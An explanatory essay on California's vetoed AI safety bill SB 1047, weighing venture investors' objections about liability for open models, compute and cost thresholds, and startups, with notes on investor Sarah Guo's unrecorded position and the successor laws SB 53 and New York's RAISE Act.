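# Sarah Guo and the venture capital case against California's SB 1047

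## The bill, and what Sarah Guo is on record as saying about it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Much of the technology industry opposed it, including venture capital investors and the startup founders they finance.

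Sarah Guo spent nearly a decade at the venture firm Greylock Partners, founded her own firm, Conviction, in 2022, and co-hosts the podcast No Priors with the investor Elad Gil. Conviction invests in AI companies, and Fortune (2025) lists two holdings that are relevant to the dispute, Mistral and Baseten. Mistral, a French company, develops open models, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters (also called weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Baseten sells inference, which means running trained models for customers. The speaker biography in Upfront Summit's *Conviction in an AI-Native World* also lists Sierra, HeyGen and Cognition, which sell AI products to businesses. Guo therefore has money in the open-model business and good reason to understand it, though Fortune's list dates from April 2025 and does not show when Conviction bought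 each stake. No public statement by her on SB 1047 has been found.

### What the bill required

The most complete account of how the bill would work is *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 18 June. The committee was hardly neutral, since it called the requirements "not onerous", but it described them one by one. Most of them remained in the final text in some form.

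The duties applied only to developers of a "covered model", meaning one whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. Developers could be located anywhere, as long as they did business in California. A company could also become a developer by fine-tuning an existing covered model, which means training it further. The June version set the threshold for this at 3 × 10^25 operations, a little under a third of the main threshold. The final text set it in dollars instead, and Andrews, in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, summarized the thresholds as $100 million to train a model or $10 million to modify one.

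Anything short of that counted as a "derivative". The June definition included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies with light fine-tuning, and copies that someone had changed in other ways, such as by connecting them to outside tools or removing their safeguards. The original developer's duties extended to derivatives, which started the dispute over liability for other people's misuse.

All of this aimed at "critical harms", of which the bill had four kinds:

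- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting on its own, in ways that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did them;
- other threats to public safety of comparable gravity.

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and tampering, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to name the tests that would show whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and state the conditions under which the developer would shut it down. Senior staff were responsible for compliance, and the company had to review the protocol every year. The June version of the bill also required the developer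 to send a copy to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

Before using or releasing the model, the developer then had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, put reasonable safeguards in place and, as far as it reasonably could, make sure others could trace the model's actions back to it. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The developer made this judgement itself, and the state issued no licence. Outside auditors would check compliance, from 2028 in the June version and every year from 2026 in the final one.

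The shutdown rule caused much alarm among people who work with open models, some of whom feared it would put a "kill switch" in every download. The June wording was narrower. A full shutdown meant halting the training, the model itself and all derivatives "controlled by a developer", which did not include a copy running on a stranger's machine. The committee made a point of telling the open-source community this.

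Once a model was released, its developer had 72 hours from learning of a safety incident to report it to the state. Incidents included theft or escape of the model's weights, a critical failure of its controls, and the model acting without a user's request, but each counted only if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

Under the bill, developers also could not stop employees from giving the attorney general evidence of violations, or punish them for doing so. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, helped add these protections after industry insiders complained that non-disclosure agreements had silenced them. In a statement quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), she argued that Californians would feel at ease with the new technology only if workers could report dangers without risking punishment. The large technology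 companies spoke out about nearly everything else in the bill but said little about this part.

The attorney general would enforce the bill and could sue for damages, an order to shut a model down, or the deletion of its weights. The June text allowed these remedies only after harm had occurred or when a threat to public safety was imminent. Civil penalties could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

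Two other parts of the bill dealt with computing clusters rather than directly with model developers. Operators of very large clusters had to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model, and keep the records for seven years. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, a rate at which a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. The bill also set up CalCompute, a public cloud cluster. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office presented it as a source of low-cost computing for researchers and startups, the group that opponents said the bill would hurt.

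### How the text changed

People argued about SB 1047 for eight months, and its text changed during that time. An objection made in April may therefore be right about the bill as it stood then but wrong about the version that reached Newsom.

| Date (2024) | Step | Main content or change |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | Duties for developers of covered models and for the cloud providers that train them; a public computing cluster |
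| 21 May | Senate passes it, 32–1 | Same basic structure |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee hearing | Ends the "limited duty exemption"; adds audits from 2028; lets the Frontier Model Division revise the computing threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million floor |
| 15 August | Wiener accepts amendments in the Appropriations Committee | Drops the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury; replaces "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" |
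| 28 August | Assembly passes it, 48–16 | August text |
| 29 August | Senate approves the amended bill, 30–9 | August text |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

The limited duty exemption had let developers avoid most of the duties for models they could show were safe enough, so the June changes made the bill stricter in that respect. The August changes mostly made it more lenient. "Reasonable assurance" had required developers to give some assurance that their model would not pose an unreasonable risk. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary legal standard of what a prudent person would do in the circumstances. Supporters said it already applied to AI developers under existing law, but critics still thought it too burdensome.

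Many of the August amendments came from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, which had offered its support if the bill changed. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi considered many of the bill's changes strict improvements but thought a few late compromises weakened its protections somewhat.

Although the text had been softened, Senate votes against the bill rose from one to nine. By then the campaign against it was far louder than in the spring. *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the early version, listed as opponents the technology trade group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

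Complaints about perjury or a powerful new state office no longer applied after August, but those about derivatives still did because the final bill covered derivatives.

### Guo on regulation and open models

If Guo discussed the bill in public, she most likely did so on her podcast. MyPodcastData's *No Priors* collects episode notes from February 2023 to March 2025, and SB 1047 appears in none of them. Guo and Gil recorded six episodes of news and opinion without a guest while the bill was pending or shortly after it failed, dated 7 March, 11 April, 9 May, 18 July, 12 September and 17 October 2024. The September episode came out while the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision. Its listed topics include consolidation among model makers, smaller models, and the way Airbnb and Uber had pushed legal boundaries. The notes give the main topics of a half-hour conversation, so they could easily omit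 a passing remark about the bill.

The hosts discussed AI regulation on the show before the bill existed. In a listener question episode on 27 April 2023, they spent about eight minutes on whether governments should regulate AI and about eight more on how regulation affects innovation. On 8 June 2023 they returned to the subject and to the comparison with nuclear power. The notes list the questions but not Guo's answers.

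Some of the podcast's guests took firmer positions, which could be mistaken for Guo's. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, argued in December 2023 that it is impossible to regulate before you innovate. In June 2024, with SB 1047 before the Assembly, Mike Knoop of the software company Zapier told Gil, who interviewed him without Guo, that it was dangerous to regulate artificial general intelligence before discovering its full potential.

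Other episodes covered subjects close to the bill's. In November 2023 both hosts interviewed Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, and discussed proposed limits on computing power and the threat of bioweapons, both of which SB 1047 would address three months later. An episode with Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, appeared four days after the veto and included a segment on fair AI regulation. In March 2025 Guo interviewed Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, whose affiliated action fund had co-sponsored the bill. They talked about national security, policy for the new administration and the security of computing hardware. The interviews with Mensch and Hendrycks show that Guo was interested in the subject, but they are no evidence of which side she took on the bill.

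Guo's recorded comments on open models are more extensive, but nearly all concern business. She and Gil discussed Meta's sponsorship of open models in October 2023, and the dispute between open and closed development in March 2024, a month after Wiener introduced his bill. TBPN Digest's *Sarah Guo on Neo Labs, AI Trading, Storytelling* (2025) summarizes a December 2025 interview in which she discussed "neo labs", new research companies that raise $50 million to $100 million or more to develop their own models. According to the summary, the case for such companies is more credible when they have a narrow focus and use pre-trained open-source models. A 2026 newsletter, The AI Corner's *Sarah Guo Is Betting Nearly a Billion Dollars*, reports her view that whether anybody wants the product is a harder question than whether a company can train the model. It also describes open models from China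 and Europe as a credible alternative for businesses unhappy with the big labs' prices, but that wording is the newsletter's and not necessarily hers.

Under the bill's August text, a neo lab that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open covered model would have become a developer with its own safety duties. It is not known whether Guo thought about the bill in those terms.

Opponents of SB 1047 argued mainly that it made developers liable for what others did with their models, that its size thresholds were badly drawn, that it would harm startups and open models, and that the law should govern uses of AI instead of the models themselves. Guo is not on record making any of these arguments against the bill. The argument about startups and open models is the closest to her known interests, but backing Mistral and seeing a commercial future for open models is compatible with supporting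 SB 1047, opposing it or having no view. Her name is not among the 228 stored signatures on the *Open Letter* that urged Newsom to veto the bill. Other venture investors signed it, including Jack Soslow of Andreessen Horowitz and Mike Maples of Floodgate, but her absence does not show what she thought of the bill.

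## Liability for misuse by others, and open models

Opponents objected that SB 1047 would make a developer liable for what other people did with its model. Andrew Ng, a machine learning pioneer, made this argument by analogy in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024). An electric motor can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that if the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small for most purposes, and the public would lose useful products as a result. He wrote that nobody knows how to build a motor that cannot do harm, or a model that others cannot adapt to harmful ends.

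Developers have less control over misuse when their models are open. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this to the copies that other people hold. Developers train their models to refuse to help with cyberattacks or bomb-making, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, and Ng knew of no defence against this. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

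In Ng's analogy, a motor maker is liable whenever anybody misuses a motor, which goes further than the bill did. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund who helped shape the bill, discussed a similar comparison with car engines on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2024. He said a manufacturer does have liability if its engine explodes when drivers misuse the car and it could reasonably have chosen a safer design. His version depends on a safer design being available, and the two sides disagreed about whether one was available for open models.

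### Why startups feared losing open models

Most startups had little reason to expect a lawsuit under SB 1047, but they feared that their suppliers would stop publishing models. *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, a July 2024 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, explained how this could happen. Many startups cannot afford to train a large model, so they build on open ones such as Meta's Llama. The largest Llama model that month had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold, which a successor could easily exceed. Meta would then have had to vouch for altered versions that it had never seen. A careful company lawyer, faced with an unclear law and millions of dollars in possible liability, would advise against publishing. The article predicted a market with strong closed models and much weaker open ones.

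Meta encouraged this fear. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, warned lawmakers in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses".

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, also applied the argument to universities in a Fortune article. *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, from CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, which opposed the bill, summarizes her case. Li argued that no developer can predict every use of a model, least of all a new coder or entrepreneur, and that penalties would make developers pull back. She said students and academics need open models to study because they have far less data and computing power than the big companies, and she called the restrictions a "death knell" for academic AI.

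Calvin took the worry about suppliers more seriously than most of the objections he heard, and said that people could hold it in good faith. He answered first that the bill would not affect any existing model, including the largest Llama, and that models below the threshold would keep improving. He then described a hypothetical case in which Meta tests a future "Llama 7" and finds that it makes attacks on critical infrastructure very easy. Meta trains the model to refuse such requests and publishes the weights, after which somebody removes the refusals for a trivial sum and causes a catastrophe. Calvin did not think Meta should be able to disclaim all responsibility for a modification it could so easily have foreseen. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was blunter, telling Understanding AI that any release the bill stopped would deserve to be stopped.

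### Whether the liability was new

In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) told the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) that they were frightening founders with a risk that already existed. Under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, anyone harmed by a model can sue its developer, whatever the model's size. His letter of 1 July said the bill's liability was much narrower, because only the attorney general could sue, and only after a catastrophe, if the developer of a covered model had neglected safety evaluation or precautions.

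Calvin made the same argument from negligence law, which requires everyone to take reasonable care not to harm others. The common law has no exception for harm done by computer. An open-source licence may disclaim liability towards the person who accepts it, but not towards a third party who gets hurt. The bill also did not impose strict liability, which would have made developers pay for harm however careful they had been.

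Jaikumar Ramaswamy, chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz, replied on 2 August (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). He argued that existing liability is limited in practice because contracts govern most software use, and where they do, courts tend to bar negligence claims for purely economic loss. The bill would add written protocols, testing, annual reviews and outside audits, although the industry had no standard measures of AI safety for auditors to apply. The bill would also let the attorney general seek large penalties and the shutdown or deletion of a model.

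Calvin's argument about victims is more convincing, since an electricity company that suffers a cyberattack will usually have no contract with the developer of the attacker's model. But Andreessen Horowitz was right that much of this was new. The final text also added its duties to those under other laws, so a suit by the state would have come on top of private lawsuits. Even if the new liability was narrow, it could only increase a developer's total exposure. Wiener's account was also too generous to the July version of the bill. According to Brookings, that version still let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred, and the August amendments removed that power.

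Ng warned in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024) that a developer might take precautions that seem reasonable today and face a jury years later, when opinion about AI has shifted. Under the final text, courts were to consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. The comparison could have hurt an open developer if the similar models were closed, because owners of closed models can monitor users. The list also did not mention a model's benefits. Understanding AI had asked whether Meta could cite them in its defense, for instance if the same model helped many more people find and fix security flaws.

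### Perjury and the shutdown rule

The legislature later removed or fixed the wording behind two of the loudest complaints. The July draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a senior officer to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener pointed out that this was false, because perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, and an honest mistake about a model does not qualify. Brookings agreed and added that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges.

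Andreessen Horowitz conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about this, but argued more carefully that officers would have to swear to the nature and magnitude of harms that even specialists cannot estimate. Officers would worry about leaving one out, and their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, so the state would learn very little from the certificates. This argument seems plausible, and it does not depend on anybody going to prison. The August amendments replaced the sworn certificate with a signed statement of compliance. The final text separately prohibited false or materially misleading statements about the safety protocol.

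The dispute over the "kill switch" was less one-sided. Wiener said in his July letter that the rule had only ever applied to models in the developer's control, and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear". The text was not that clear because, as Andreessen Horowitz noticed, the words about control applied only to derivatives and not to the covered model itself. Wiener's reading was still reasonable, since an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, but Brookings judged the text ambiguous enough to confuse people. In August, Li still feared that programmers would hesitate to build on software that somebody might delete. The final version of the bill added the missing words about control.

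Andreessen Horowitz also argued that developers would have to build a shutdown switch into every model, because they cannot know before training whether the model will be covered. It is hard to believe that a company about to spend $100 million on computing would not know. The firm made a sounder point when it warned that a shutdown would cut off startups that use a model on the developer's own servers. The final text required developers to consider disruption to critical infrastructure before shutting a model down, but gave ordinary business customers no similar protection.

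### One attack under the May and final texts

Suppose that after the start of 2026, when the bill's penalties would have taken effect, a firm trains an open model using more than 10^26 operations and $150 million of computing. Somebody else fine-tunes a copy for $2 million, and a criminal uses that copy in a cyberattack on the power grid that causes $600 million in damage. The bill's definition of critical harm named cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so this attack would have fitted it more easily than a fraud of the same size.

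The May wording, which appears as deleted text in the June draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), placed the safety duties on the developer of the original model. A modified copy counted as a derivative however much anyone had changed it, and only an "entirely independently trained" model did not count as one. The fine-tuner in the example therefore owed no safety duty, and would have owed none even after spending $100 million. Critics were right about this defect, which Brookings lists among the bill's real problems. In June Wiener limited it by no longer counting a model as a derivative if its fine-tuning had used more than a quarter of the computing used to train the original.

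According to Digital Policy Alert, the May version of the bill let the firm claim the limited duty exemption if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability, after allowing for later modifications by others. That test was demanding, and closer to the proof of safety that critics complained about than the "reasonable assurance" standard that replaced it. Without the exemption, the firm had to set up reasonable safeguards against misuse of the model or its derivatives, and withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

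To win, the attorney general would have had to show that the firm had claimed the exemption unreasonably or that its precautions had fallen short. The firm could hardly have called the fine-tuning unforeseeable, since researchers had already shown how easily it removes safeguards. At that stage, the bill capped penalties at 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. Computing costs alone would have put those caps at $15 million and $45 million, and other development costs would have raised them. A court could also have awarded damages to the people harmed.

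Under the final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the fine-tuner would again have owed no safety duty, because only fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million would have made them a developer. The fine-tuner and the criminal could still be liable under other laws, including the criminal law on cyberattacks.

The firm's position was less clear than either side assumed. The final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded the $2 million copy. The drafters probably did not intend that, and the host of 80,000 Hours told listeners that the original developer stayed responsible for fine-tuning below $10 million. A defence lawyer would still have argued for the literal reading. The attorney general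 could have answered that if the criminal had combined the copy with other software, it was a derivative regardless of what the fine-tuning cost. A broader answer was that the firm's duties also covered the original model. Its protocol had to explain how it tested for the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "materially enabling" a critical harm.

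The damage alone would not have proved the case. The attorney general would have had to establish roughly the following:

- the firm failed to take reasonable care, or released the model despite an unreasonable risk;
- the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it, and did not merely repeat information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere;
- the firm's violation caused the damage.

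The final text applied the same percentages only to the cost of the computing used for training, so the maximum civil penalty was $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. The attorney general could also recover monetary damages, punitive damages and legal fees, and the text did not cap damages. If a court had made the firm pay for the whole loss, the firm would have owed $600 million, forty times the maximum penalty for a first violation. The firm could not have used its licence to pass this liability on to the people who downloaded the model, because the bill voided such terms.

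### What a developer can do before release

The firm in the example could not supervise its model after publishing it, so whether it took reasonable care depends on what it could have done earlier. Opponents thought the only effective precaution was not to publish. Some of their best evidence came from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In its June analysis, the committee noted that the original developer would have to guarantee the model's safety even after fine-tuning that used almost a third as much computing as the original training, and doubted that this was possible. According to leaked figures, which the committee treated with caution, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). OpenAI had reported that its models begin to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000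 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of that amount.

These figures, like the $2.50 that Brookings cites, concern models from 2024 or earlier, all below the bill's threshold. They are strong evidence that a developer could not at the time rely on trained refusals to protect an open model. But a developer can still fine-tune the model itself, as an attacker would, to find out what it can do without its refusals. The June draft called for this almost explicitly, with tests that included modifications by outside experts trying to bring out dangerous abilities. If the model without refusals adds little to what a criminal could find elsewhere, the developer can publish the model at low risk. If it is dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private and sell access through its own servers, or try to train a version that lacks the dangerous knowledge.

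So developers could lower the risk, but for the most dangerous models the only dependable way was to withhold the weights. Calvin accepted that result. The Understanding AI article argued that it made sense if large models threatened human survival, but much less sense for more ordinary dangers. It noted that nobody thinks manufacturers should stop selling trucks because people can turn them into bombs.

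Withholding a model also achieves less if someone else publishes an equally capable one. The argument in 2024 was largely about Meta, but by 2026 The AI Corner, the newsletter that profiled Guo, described Chinese and European open models as a credible alternative for businesses. Wiener said the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the draft did not mention doing business in the state, and that courts presume a state's laws do not apply outside its borders. The final definition of a developer did not mention doing business in California either. A foreign laboratory that published its weights and sold nothing in California would have been hard to sue, and Californians could have downloaded its model as easily as any other.

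## Whether the thresholds would have spared startups

Supporters of SB 1047 told worried founders that the bill placed no duties on a company that spent less than $100 million on training a model. The bill's sponsors wrote in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that most AI startups, and everyone who only builds applications, would have "little or no new duties". thezvi called this the one thing to know about the bill, apart from its rules for fine-tuning and computing clusters.

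Investors doubted that the thresholds meant much or would stay fixed. In the interview *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), Anjney Midha, then a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, compared counting operations to weighing the steel in a car, which is a poor guide to what the car can do. He expected much smaller models to match the largest models of 2024 before long, and the threshold to come to cover startups as a result. In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz called the thresholds "arbitrary and shifting" and cited the American export controls of the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by a speed that any smartphone now exceeds.

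The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the threshold of 10^26 operations mirrored the one in President Biden's executive order on AI. But the European Union had chosen 10^25, as Clark (2024) pointed out in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, and the tenfold gap suggests that nobody knew where danger began. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in June that a 10^25 model might one day be capable of a critical harm, and that 10^26 models might turn out to be harmless.

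### From similar performance to a minimum cost

The early drafts supported Midha's worry. As Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models above 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks, with no cost condition. Even a model that fell short on one benchmark counted if its general capability was similar. The Senate Judiciary Committee described the March version similarly.

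The April draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), compared models with what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024. That standard would have stayed fixed while training methods improved, so a developer would have needed less computing each year to reach it. A startup could eventually have become subject to the bill with a fairly cheap model.

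A startup could have claimed the bill's limited duty exemption. A model qualified if another model, not covered by the bill, plainly lacked hazardous abilities, scored higher on every relevant benchmark, and was at least as capable in general. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a post on the blog thezvi, argued that a developer behind the frontier only had to point out that its model qualified. That understates the difficulty, because the developer had to certify the basis for the exemption under penalty of perjury, and a small company would have wanted a lawyer for that.

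In June Wiener dropped the performance test and added the $100 million cost condition, so a newly trained model was now covered only if it exceeded both the compute and cost thresholds. thezvi, who supported the bill, was dismayed that the law would now grow weaker over time instead of stricter.

Midha's interview appeared after this change. He said the dollar figure had "the same fundamental flaws" as the count of operations, but it did not have the flaw he had just described. If better methods had let a startup match an old 10^26 model with a tenth of the computing, the June text would not have covered the startup's model. The smartphone comparison also fails, because a smartphone's worth of computing will never cost $100 million.

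### What the thresholds came to in money

An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a large training run, or about 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, and the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 takes about 21 million. The rental price of the chips then determined whether the final bill applied to runs of that size.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Above $100 million? | Cost of 3 × 10^25 operations | Above $10 million? |
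|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | $28 million | No | $8 million | No |
| $1.00 | $69 million | No | $21 million | Yes |
| $2.00 | $139 million | Yes | $42 million | Yes |
| $3.99 | $277 million | Yes | $83 million | Yes |

When computing costs less than $1.44 an hour, the cost condition determines whether a new model is covered. At $1 an hour, $100 million buys 1.44 × 10^26 operations, and a developer could have used all of them without owing any duty. Cheaper computing would therefore have reduced the number of models covered by the bill, and larger training budgets would have increased it.

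The usual summary of the fine-tuning rule, that spending $10 million made a company a developer, left out the compute threshold, which was harder to meet. At $2 an hour, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of that threshold. To reach it at that price, a startup would have had to spend about $42 million fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The $10 million condition would have exempted additional companies only if the price had fallen below 48 cents an hour, because only then could a company reach the compute threshold for less than $10 million.

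In 2024 people on both sides expected computing to get cheaper. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, roughly estimated that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, or $110 million on older A100 chips. Citing this estimate, thezvi thought the price would probably drop below $100 million that year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also expected the price to fall, and said the legislature might then have to revise the cost figure.

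A continued fall in rental prices could have taken models out of the bill's coverage, but according to IntuitionLabs, H100 list prices rose at several providers in 2026, and by October both Runpod and Lambda charged $3.99 an hour. At that rate, the run in the example would cost $277 million. Large customers pay less than list price and newer chips do more work per dollar, so 10^26 operations probably cost much less than that today.

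### Which costs counted

Midha asked whether the $100 million threshold included data purchases, researchers' salaries, earlier training runs, payments for human feedback on a model's answers, or the cost of a base model trained by someone else. He said startups could not afford to settle such questions.

The final text settled most of these questions. AGORA's archived copy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, defines training cost as the cost of computing alone, at the average market price of cloud computing when training starts, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". That leaves out salaries, data and payments to human raters. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's model would have counted only the cost of its own fine-tuning.

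The bill's text still did not say whether abandoned or exploratory runs counted towards the finished model's total, and "average market price" was ambiguous. In October 2026 Amazon's cloud service charged $5.97 an hour for an H100 under a prepaid plan and $6.88 on demand, according to IntuitionLabs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes price indices built by polling providers and buyers, with separate figures for on-demand rental and for contracts of up to five years. A developer near the threshold would have had to choose an average and defend it, which would have been a real nuisance, but only for companies about to spend something like $100 million on one model.

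### Which startups would have crossed the line

Andreessen Horowitz wrote that training costs "routinely exceed" $100 million even for early-stage AI startups, and that many had raised well over that amount to pay for training. But a funding round also pays for staff, data, failed experiments and several generations of models, while the bill's threshold applied to the computing used to train one model. Most of the neo labs that Guo later described, which raised $50 million to $100 million or somewhat more, would have stayed below the threshold.

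A year after the bill's introduction, even a leading laboratory could stay below the threshold. Anthropic said that its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model used fewer than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note that Willison (2025) posted. Early-stage startups are unlikely to have routinely spent more. Anthropic added that its future models would be much bigger, and some young companies have raised enough money to cross the threshold too, but they are not the small firms described to lawmakers in the letter.

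The letter also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4) and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. This was a misreading, because the 3 × 10^25 threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, while the letter counted the computing behind whole models.

Its growth figure is more useful. If training computing grows 4.1-fold a year, a developer starting from the largest Llama model of July 2024 would reach 10^26 operations in about eight months. Eric He had likewise written in POLITICO in March that covered models did not yet exist but could within a year (*As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark*, 2024). Such growth would have brought the richest developers under the bill first, and startups only if their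 own training budgets passed $100 million.

The firm's letter was wrong to say that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, because making a derivative did not in itself make someone a developer. It was right that the fine-tuning threshold had no minimum cost at the time, but the August amendments added one. Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the amendments also protected people who start from an open model with an unknown history, since only the fine-tuning a company did itself would count towards its total.

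### Who could move the line

Under the final text, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset both operation counts through regulation by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The dollar figures would have risen with inflation from 2026, and any other change to them would have required a new law.

Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the earlier version gave the Frontier Model Division "unchecked discretion" to draw in startups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which proposed the power to change the thresholds, considered it tightly constrained, because the agency had to base any new threshold on scientific literature and accepted standards and aim it at the riskiest models. The bill's dollar floor mattered more than how tightly the power was constrained. If the agency had cut the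 main threshold to 10^25 operations, a training run of that size at $2 an hour would have cost $14 million and stayed outside the bill.

The $10 million floor for fine-tuning would have had almost no effect at 2024 prices, but it would have limited how far a regulator could extend the bill's coverage by later lowering the operation count. Founders who feared that the law would gradually cover smaller companies therefore had to worry about the legislature, which could change the floor itself.

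### Startups that only used large models

A threshold for developers does not reassure the many startups that depend on someone else's large model. Raising the threshold from $100 million to $200 million would have helped them only if it exempted the developer of that model.

Some early provisions would have affected these customers more directly. The March version required the original developer to place reasonable requirements on those who built derivatives, so a startup could have faced the bill's duties through its supplier's terms of use. The bill also would have required developers of covered models and operators of large clusters to publish uniform prices. Cluster operators could still have offered discounts to public bodies, universities and non-commercial researchers, but this exception did not include startups, which often receive cheap cloud credits. According to Calvin, the August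 amendments removed the pricing rule after startups and larger companies complained of unintended consequences.

The August amendments also reduced the risk that a court would shut down a supplier's model that these startups relied on. The amended bill no longer listed shutdown or deletion as remedies, though a court could still have issued an injunction.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed Wiener's follow-up bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) describes a different size test, under which anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", whatever the computing cost. The heavier duties, such as publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that, together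 with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Lawmakers raised that figure from $100 million before passing the bill.

SB 1047 would not have covered a startup that trained the model in the example at $1 an hour, but SB 53 does. The newer law places few requirements on a startup with revenue below $500 million. It must publish a short report with facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. It must also avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect protections for whistleblowers, but it doesn't need an outside audit. A revenue test also addresses the complaint about small firms better than a cost test, since a startup can spend heavily on computing long before it has much revenue.

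New York also switched to a revenue test. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, much like SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that replaced this threshold with California's $500 million revenue test. The amendments also set a start date of January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how the law works in force.

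SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and nobody appears to have published an estimate of its effect on startup formation, investment or relocation in California. That effect would be hard to estimate because the law barely affects most startups, and companies move for many reasons. Andreessen Horowitz cited moves and expansions out of state by Apple, HP and Tesla, and a loss of technology jobs in San Francisco and San Jose between 2022 and 2023, all before SB 1047 existed.

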